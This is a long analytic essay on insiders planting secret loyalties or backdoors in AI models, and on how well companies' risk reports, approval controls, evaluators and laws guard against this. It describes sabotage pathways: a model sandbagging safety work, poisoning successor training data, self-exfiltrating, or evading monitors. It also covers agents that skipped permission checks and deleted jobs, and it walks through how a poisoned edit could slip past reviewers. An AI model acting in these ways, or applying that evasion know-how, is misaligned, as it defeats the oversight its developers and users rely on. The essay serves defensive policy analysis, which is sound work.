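OpenAI sorts its safeguards into those against malicious users, those against a misaligned model, and security controls. A secret loyalty doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The person who plants it has bad intentions but needn't be using the product. The model works against its developer, but its training did what that person wanted, and nobody has stolen anything. A company with these categories could still deal with secret loyalties under one of them, but somebody would have to decide which.

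Anthropic explains its reasoning in much more detail than the frameworks do, so readers can more easily see where its argument covers a planted loyalty and where it doesn't. A company that published less could have the same gaps, or worse ones, without anyone outside noticing.

### The sabotage argument

In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of its models sabotaging their users. The company said then that its policy had so far taken effect mainly to address dangerous misuse by humans, and that its misalignment commitments concerned risks that start with a model's own behaviour. A planted goal fits neither category fully, because the model acts by itself but the human who planted the goal is partly responsible.

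Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6. It defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper, on its own initiative, with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, which make four pairs:

- The model quietly does poor work on safety research, or sabotages a particular piece of it.
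- It leaves backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use, or poisons their training data.
- It copies itself to outside computers, or keeps running unnoticed inside the company.
- It sabotages research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

The pathway about poisoned training data comes closest to the subject of secret loyalties, but in it the model does the poisoning. The report covers the possibility that Claude would slip bad examples into its successor's training data, but not that an employee would do the same, because Anthropic excludes "threat models where intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". A check of the data might catch either one, but Anthropic didn't set out to estimate how likely it is to catch the employee, who may know more about the check than Claude does.

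In the report, Anthropic argues that its normal training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that its assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from an assessment like this one. It also argues that Opus 4.6 is not good enough at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do anything ambitious while the company is monitoring it.

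The claim about normal training is based partly on experience with the previous model. Many people had used Opus 4.5 for serious work without seeing signs of a hidden agenda, and Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 in much the same way. Anthropic admits that deliberate poisoning could make the new model behave differently from the old one even if the company changed nothing else in training. It has measures against most forms of such sabotage but says it "cannot rule them out definitively".

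The other evidence comes from attempts to deliberately make misaligned models. Anthropic found that small changes to its training process did not readily produce a model with a subtle or consistent hidden goal. For the auditing game in which teams looked for a reward-hacking objective, its researchers had to use heavy-handed training to instil the objective, then a lot more training to stop the model from readily revealing it. The need for so much deliberate training is good evidence that such a model would not arise by accident, though an insider might do that training on purpose. It is also slightly reassuring about insiders, because a large amount of extra training gives colleagues more to notice than a few edited examples would.

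Anthropic says backdoors from intentional data poisoning are "especially difficult to catch", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

### Checks on the training data

By April 2026, Anthropic was describing its checks on training more fully. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which concerns the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, sorts the ways a model could become misaligned by whether they would leave signs in the data used after pretraining. Backdoors inserted through data poisoning are among those that should leave signs. Inductive backdoors, which a model picks up from examples that each look harmless, are among those that would not.

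That division is reasonable, but which list an attack belongs on depends on the attacker's skill. Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations would be on the first list, because anyone who read one could see what was wrong. The payment-software examples would probably be on the second. Anthropic expects the misalignment on the second list to be less severe because it has no reason to expect an accident to produce a coherent, strategic or covert goal. That reason doesn't apply if somebody designed the examples to produce such a goal.

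Before training, Anthropic evaluates its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. It looks for tasks that a model could cheat on or whose instructions don't match their rewards. During training, it monitors what the model does in these tasks, and it uses the same tools to filter the data for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic says the evaluation found numerous faulty environments, but the company hasn't measured how many the evaluation misses, and it knows that it trained on some before catching them.

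A separate evaluation looks for training environments that might teach a model to seek power. For the February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its full training codebase and had it score each environment from 0 to 100. None scored above 18, apart from a few where the scoring failed to run. In August, Anthropic used a Mythos model for the scoring. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of this check but warns that it assumes the environments are what they appear to be. An insider would have good reason to disguise one. The check also looks for a general tendency to seek resources and influence, and a model could learn to favour one politician or supplier without developing that tendency.

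These checks are still the most relevant defence in Anthropic's documents, because they examine material that an attacker would have to change. They would be more convincing if Anthropic had tested whether someone who knew the filters could get a secret loyalty past them. Anthropic had people attack one key component of its reinforcement-learning monitoring, but such a test would need to cover more than that.

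### A separate claim for goals that somebody planted

Anthropic's next full risk report, published on 14 August 2026, did address planted goals. It calls misalignment "engineered" if a human or an AI caused it on purpose, including by poisoning data, and "naturally emerging" if nobody did. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, Anthropic breaks the total risk into three terms:

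total risk = natural risk through the eight pathways + natural risk through other pathways + engineered risk

It then splits the first term into misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each of these it considers

chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

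Most of the argument is about these quantities. Only the last of its eight claims addresses the engineered term, which covers a human planting a goal in the model. Anthropic rates this risk as low and concludes that the rest of the analysis can leave it out.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* gives two reasons for the low rating. Anthropic thinks it would be difficult to insert a capable backdoor undetected under its current training process. It also thinks few people would want to insert one, because people act in their own interest and almost nobody would benefit from a catastrophe.

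The argument about motive is the weaker of the two. It may well be true that hardly anyone at an AI company wants a catastrophe, but someone could plant a loyalty for another reason. Thezvi points out that somebody could introduce a flaw for one purpose and end up causing something much worse. Someone plotting to seize power, as in the coup argument, would also be acting in their own interest, since they expect to be in charge afterwards. The argument is most convincing when applied to people with nothing to gain, who were never the main concern.

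The difficulty of inserting a backdoor is a better reason, at least for outsiders. For an employee, the difficulty depends on what that employee can read and change, which can't be determined from the published experiments. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic is right to rate the engineered risk as low for now, but he doesn't think this is obvious and keeps some of his doubts private. He is more worried about misalignment as a whole and would be inclined to rate that risk as medium.

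Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". But as thezvi notices, Anthropic had already rated the engineered part of that risk "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the labels mean the same thing throughout, Anthropic considers a planted goal a bigger risk than the natural misalignment that takes up most of its analysis. The labels have no strict definitions, though, so this may just be loose wording.

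### Insiders and the security standard

Anthropic's claim that planting a backdoor is difficult depends partly on how well it controls access. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's report, the company's current security for model weights, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can reliably stop such attackers.

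In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the term "sophisticated insiders" includes those who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request more access to them. Many of the people who train a model would presumably qualify because of their jobs, even if they have no skill at espionage. RAND puts insiders at level 3, alongside organised criminals, so a company that excludes them can't claim full protection at that level.

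The August report lists ten security controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without revealing which six. Some of the ten, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the network, work only against theft. Others also help against tampering. For example, requiring two people to approve access to the weights could stop a lone employee from swapping a checkpoint. None of the ten is specifically about who may edit training examples, so the list leaves out data poisoning, which is not surprising in an appendix on weight security.

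Anthropic takes insiders seriously in its plans for more capable models. Its policy sets a threshold for models that can automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not make a catastrophe much more likely. The argument has to account for unauthorised changes to models, and the controls should restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic also wants a strong argument that nobody has trained the models, deliberately or inadvertently, to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

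This is the clearest statement about secret loyalties in any of the company's documents, though the policy doesn't use the term. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unless its competitors do. It also doesn't think its models have reached the threshold. In one test reported in August, its best internal model correctly diagnosed 62.8% of a set of technical problems that staff had solved. Anthropic associates a score of 85% with a model that could replace its researchers.

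If Banerjee is right that a model needs only junior-level skills to pass on a loyalty, this threshold is too high. Anthropic writes in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding protections might be sensible, but it doesn't set any.

Anthropic promises something more modest for itself, which it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to log all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by humans or models, and training data that conflicts with the published constitution describing how Claude should behave. This would be the first measure in its documents to show the same reviewer both a person's actions and the data that person changed. However, it is still a goal, and thezvi thinks Anthropic is not close to achieving everything on its list of plans. Forethought suggests that research might show a defender can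 win only by recording all the training data, in which case companies would have to build the recording systems well in advance.

### Gaps that Anthropic disclosed

One incident in the August report shows that Anthropic's monitoring had major gaps. An employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record.

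Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. These gaps weaken Banerjee's hope that attackers will give themselves away by asking an AI to do the technical work. Suppose an employee made 20 such requests through a channel where Anthropic's monitor checks 0.2% of the traffic, the rate the company gives for some internal use. The chance that the monitor would check at least one is 1 − 0.998<sup>20</sup>, or about 4%. The chance is much higher with common coding tools, because Anthropic samples 25% of their potentially harmful actions and runs a simpler monitor on much of the rest. The monitors check for attempts to damage the alignment of future models, so they might flag a request to plant a loyalty if it came through traffic they cover.

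Safeguards can also fail to cover contractors. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers chat with its models and give feedback. According to Ai.rud.is, this affected roughly 50,000 workers and about 133 million exchanges. Only the vendors had vetted the workers. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. When Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

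The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms a source of risk in its February report. The concern was that a contractor might get help with a weapon, and nobody has suggested that any contractor poisoned the feedback. But human feedback is also training data, so a company that overlooks the risk of contractors misusing its models could also overlook the risk of them poisoning the data. Anthropic would have been relying on the vendors to know who the contractors were.

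### What outside reviewers have checked

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, has reviewed some of these arguments. Anthropic (2025) let METR read the redacted parts of its pilot report, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. The pilot's subject was misaligned models acting on their own, so METR's agreement does not rule out the possibility that someone planted a loyalty in them.

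Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company-wide assessment from February, rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which the reviewers again had some unpublished material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this rating. The rating could still be correct. But Anthropic's strictest recommendations about insiders apply only once its models can automate research, so a weak argument about how near that is also weakens the case for waiting to apply them.

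A METR staff member also spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic says none was as severe as those it already knew about, but thezvi, on reflection, did not find this comforting. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the whole August report but hadn't.

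### Who is responsible on paper

Anthropic's documents divide the problem roughly as follows:

| Question | Where Anthropic deals with it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model develop a dangerous goal by accident? | The main misalignment argument | Audits, training checks, monitoring |
| Did somebody plant one? | A single claim outside the main argument | The difficulty of evading detection, and a lack of motive |
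| Could somebody steal the weights? | The ASL-3 security standard | Access controls, with sophisticated insiders out of scope |
| Could an insider change a model? | Recommendations for a later threshold | Restrictions on staff, monitoring, evidence about the model's goals |

The second and fourth rows depend on each other. Misalignment assessors leave out planted goals, largely because they expect security and training checks to make them hard to plant. But the security standard leaves out the insiders best placed to plant them. For the later threshold, the policy says that showing nobody has deliberately trained a dangerous goal into a model will probably require much the same measures as for misaligned AI. These include restrictions and code review, which are security work, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people, which comes from the alignment assessment. That assessment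 has caught models that sabotaged openly, but Anthropic does not claim the same for models trained to hide their sabotage.

So an alignment researcher could reasonably assume that nobody has tampered with the training data, while a security engineer could reasonably assume that an audit would detect any tampering. Each would be relying on work that the other's team hasn't committed to in its documents.

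Anthropic may have procedures that close this gap and choose not to describe them. A public list of insider controls would help anyone trying to avoid them, and Anthropic says it withheld details of its monitoring weaknesses for a similar reason. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also do far more against tampering than their frameworks mention. But redaction protects mainly against outsiders. Anthropic made the unredacted text of both the February report on Opus 4.6 and the April update available to its technical employees. If it did the same in August, a technical employee who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model could read about the weaknesses that the public version leaves out.

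## Controls on who can change a model

An employee who knows where a company's monitoring is weak still needs permission to make changes, and the company can limit that permission. Under multi-party approval, a change takes effect only after a second person agrees to it. With separated duties, no one person controls several stages of the work. An append-only log records every change in entries that nobody can edit or delete. Banerjee and Aarne recommend versions of these controls for training data, the filters that screen it, and the release of a finished model.

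### One edit, from author to release

Suppose the engineer who favours the payment firm edits 300 example answers, 40 of them for users who want an online shop, and makes the assistant choose the firm in all 40. The log records her name, the time, and the text before and after each edit, but not that the firm is paying her.

She may want to check that 40 examples are enough by training a small test model on them. If the company separates duties strictly, she has to ask a colleague to start the training run, and the colleague might wonder why. If she can start it herself, it appears in the log. But as Forethought notes, technical staff often fine-tune models for their research, so one more small run wouldn't look odd.

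Her edits then go to a second approver. If he reads all 300, he may notice that every shop uses the same supplier. If he reads 30 at random, he will see about four of the 40, and four recommendations of a well-known product look normal. If he is a good programmer but knows nothing about payment software, he can confirm that the code runs, but not that the assistant's technical reason for choosing the firm is sound. If she splits the work into ten batches for ten approvers, none of them sees the pattern. Someone who thought to search the log for all her edits that mention payments would find it in minutes.

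A different team assembles the dataset and checks it against the list of approved edits. They would catch her if she added a 301st example without approval, but they would not flag the 300 because all of them are approved.

Separating duties probably helps most at the testing stage, because an insider can't train the model to pass tests she can't read. The testers would still have to think to check payment suppliers.

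At release, several people check the test scores and confirm that the file matches its signed checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne propose that they also record how the company intends the model to behave. An investigator who later found the preference could use that record to show that nobody had asked for it, but the approvers would still have no reason to object at release.

These controls work best against someone who changes data without approval or submits examples as blatant as Lamerton and Roger's. They are much weaker against a subtle change that goes through the proper process. They also don't work if someone can bypass the process, as somebody did when changing Grok's prompt.

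### How well such controls work in other fields

Companies rarely publish how many attacks their approval rules have stopped. The best measurements come from other fields, and they mostly concern honest mistakes.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses in a children's hospital give 3,563 doses that required a second check. The second nurse checked independently for only 1% of those doses. For 92.5%, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second, and for the remaining 6.5% the check was missing or incomplete. Where the check was mandatory, the researchers found no significant link between checking and fewer errors. An approver who reads an engineer's explanation before reading her examples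 could be influenced in much the same way, so a company should probably show him the examples first.

Independent reviewers also miss problems. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better. The developers knew they were looking for flaws, unlike most people who approve training data.

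Even strict rules fail when people stop following them. The American military requires repeated checks on nuclear weapons and doesn't let anyone work on them alone. In August 2007, airmen at a base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people had skipped required checks, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

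Insider-threat programmes, which combine computer monitoring with reports from colleagues, have a similar weakness. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents online for months before his arrest in April 2023. Supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that some had deliberately not reported everything they knew, and that a full report would probably have shortened the leak by months.

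Reproducible builds are a more encouraging example, although the case for them here rests on how the control works, not on measured results. Several parties independently build a program from the same source code and compare the resulting files. If a second party had built Orion on a clean computer, the comparison would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the second file would have lacked the backdoor. An AI company can't easily repeat a training run exactly, but it can have two teams assemble the same dataset from the log and compare hashes. That would catch an edit made outside the approval process, but not any of the engineer's 300 edits.

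### When the insider is the boss

Owners and executives committed 19% of the 1,921 workplace frauds covered in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations*, but their frauds caused a median loss of $500,000, compared with $60,000 for frauds by ordinary employees.

A chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model could ask for direct access to the training data, saying that a release is urgent, or tell the approver that a customer needs the change. If the security team objected, he could have someone friendlier review the objection. An append-only log would still record what he did, if he can't appoint or dismiss the people who control it.

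Forethought proposes security controls that would prevent anyone, however senior, from acting alone to change the weights or use a version of the model without safeguards. Companies could also avoid training such versions. Even after AI can do all the development work, separate human teams would each control a stage of it, so a company's leader couldn't replace them all with one obedient system. Anthropic also recommends restrictions on the chief executive, but only for models more capable than today's.

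Forethought admits that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to have them anyway. Removing some of them, such as terms in a government contract, would require other people's consent. An executive might also consider planting a loyalty only if it were easy, in which case a moderate obstacle could be enough to deter them. That is plausible for an opportunist, but a moderate obstacle wouldn't do much to stop someone who has planned for years.

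A board of directors is also the natural choice to enforce the rules against the executive, since it can dismiss him. American public companies offer a useful precedent, since a committee of independent directors, not the chief executive, hires the financial auditor. But a board can find it very hard to act against a popular leader, especially if its evidence is a log that few people understand. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave.

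The government could also enforce these controls. Forethought suggests contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous deployments. That works against a chief executive acting alone, but not if the head of state is part of the plot. Forethought therefore also recommends sharing information with legislators from all major parties.

### Outside evaluators, auditors and red teams

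Of the main outside checks that companies and governments had agreed to or proposed by November 2026, only a proposal for government red teams explicitly targets planted loyalties. Apollo Research, listed in the table, is an independent evaluator like METR.

| Check | Status | What it examines | Would it look for planted loyalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Announced October 2026 | Models, safety practices, handling of risk | It could, but that isn't its stated task |
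| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed November 2026, for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Partly |
| METR at OpenAI | Agreed November 2026 | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Only if one showed up there |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Whether a company's own controls work | Only if the company has a control for them |
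| Illinois law | Audits from 2028 | Compliance | Only if the requirements cover them |
| Government red teams | Proposed | Whether attackers can tamper with a model | Yes |

The first three come from a pledge that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the METR team has company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

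This is about as much access as an outsider could hope for. The team could read the logs, ask who approved the engineer's edits and talk to the approvers. But they would need a reason to look at those 300 examples among everything else. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, but would still rather have them there than not.

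OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo's six-person team will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subversion and whether OpenAI could detect a model reasoning about subversion. It will see relevant training data and records of changes to training, so it has a real chance of noticing a crude loyalty. But its task concerns models that work against their developer's intentions, and if an executive planted the loyalty, it isn't clear whose intentions count as the developer's. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The commentator thezvi welcomes the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls well short of Altman's pledge. None of the evaluators has access to staff conversations on Slack, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety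 rules.

Evaluators have mostly looked for problems other than planted loyalties. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered misalignment in AI agents that the companies use internally. METR lists later reviews of misalignment, automated research and the monitoring of agents, but no search for planted loyalties. When Amodei called in June for mandatory outside testing, he named cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An evaluator might count a secretly loyal model as a loss of control, although the model's principal would still control it.

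Evaluators also need to be independent of the company, because a firm that depends on an executive's goodwill is a poor choice to investigate that executive. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

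The White House accord at least involves the board, because an independent committee of directors receives the reports of an outside auditor or evaluator. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have this auditor assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack other systems, but not data poisoning or loyalties. A company could still choose to include a search for hidden loyalties in the accord's "alignment" controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

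An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance auditor checks whether a company has met its obligations. If a company has promised to have two people approve changes to training data, the auditor can check whether two people approved the engineer's edits. Two people did approve them, so the company would pass this check.

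MINT Lab also describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the outside evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts could matter more for planted loyalties than for most other risks, because it prevents an insider from training a model to pass the tests.

Banerjee and Aarne propose a more direct check, in which government-funded teams try to compromise AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into training systems, while specialist firms would try to plant hidden behaviour from the inside. The specialists would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages each round, which would show how much protection is enough to stop them. They would work on a copy of the training system, because a successful attack on a real run could ruin it. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies, and by the third year it could become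 compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

Such exercises can reveal failures that a review of paperwork would miss. In 2015, officials posing as passengers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners had procedures, training and supervisors. But a copy of a training system may be easier or harder to attack than the real one, and Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure how to test poisoning of pretraining data.

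### Colleagues who speak up

Companies discover fraud most often through tips, which exposed 43% of the cases in the 2024 *Report to the Nations*. About half of those tips came from employees. The colleague who runs the engineer's test model, or an approver who is told to stop asking questions, may know more than any auditor. Forethought therefore recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

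Existing protection may not cover these people. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A data engineer who suspected that a colleague was taking money from a payment firm would probably have to rely on ordinary employment law.

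Employees also need to believe that it is safe to talk to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them think they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the dismissed employees said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make embedded evaluators less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals, because much of their advantage over other auditors comes from what staff can tell them.

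### Buying from several developers

A customer who can't check a developer's controls can avoid relying on a single developer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that its staff can use each model to check the others' work. Forethought wants this for military systems in particular.

A buyer could test the coding assistant by asking three companies' models to build the same 500 online shops. If one model chose the payment firm 60% of the time and the others chose it 25% of the time, someone should find out why. The difference might be innocent, since the companies train on different data. But the comparison partly makes up for the auditors' lack of a clean copy, and the buyer wouldn't need anyone's permission to run it.

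The benefit depends on the models failing independently. If each of three models has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%, so the buyer is more likely to get a bad model than if it bought only one. The chance that a given model and its checker are both compromised is 0.25% if attacks are independent. But if a fifth of compromises came through something the two companies share, such as a data vendor or the same public web pages, the chance of both being compromised would be at least 1%.

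Experience with ordinary software suggests that independence is hard to get. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write a program to the same specification and ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have by chance. A planted loyalty is deliberate, so two companies are less likely to share one by accident, but both checkers could easily miss it for the same reason.

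### Misusing access that the employer granted

Criminal law may not deter the engineer much, because her employer permitted her to edit the data. Banerjee and Aarne consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, untested against employees with this kind of permission, and the closest court decisions support different answers about whether it applies.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database. The law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not those who use the open parts for a bad reason. An engineer who put a backdoor in a model they were authorised to change could make the same argument.

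Another part of the Act covers people who intentionally damage a computer system without authorisation, and defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data or a program. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, who had deleted his employer's files before quitting. His job gave him the ability to delete files but did not authorise him to do damage. Prosecutors could argue that poisoned examples damage a model by harming its integrity. The engineer's lawyer would reply that editing examples was her job and that the model works as well as ever.

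If an insider is paid to tamper with a model, the payment might be easier to prosecute than the tampering. Federal fraud law covers employees who take kickbacks, and California has a law against commercial bribery. Neither would help against someone who planted a loyalty out of conviction. An executive would be even harder to prosecute, because he can authorise the change himself. Planting a loyalty may not be illegal in itself, so Forethought wants a separate prohibition.

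### What the controls cost

If a company has 200 people who each make five changes a week to training data or code, and a second person spends 15 minutes checking each change, the checking takes 250 hours a week, or the full working time of about six people. A large AI company could afford this, but 15 minutes isn't long enough to read the engineer's batch of 300 examples, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. Waiting for approval may be a greater burden than the checking itself, since a researcher might want to try several versions in a day.

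The company could keep experiments fast by applying strict rules only to data for models it plans to release, but the engineer could then use the experimental systems to perfect her examples before submitting them. Banerjee and Aarne think these delays are a major reason companies don't adopt such controls, and they want research into versions that cause less friction. Forethought adds that an executive will find it harder to justify removing a control if it barely slows anyone down.

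Adding approvers makes tampering harder, but it also makes theft easier, because each one learns something about the company's data and methods. Companies also fear that outside evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Evaluators are targets themselves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

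OpenAI dealt with this in a three-week pilot that summer by accompanying the two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, and keeping their laptops on the premises. The researchers still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what was removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't checked the fixes.
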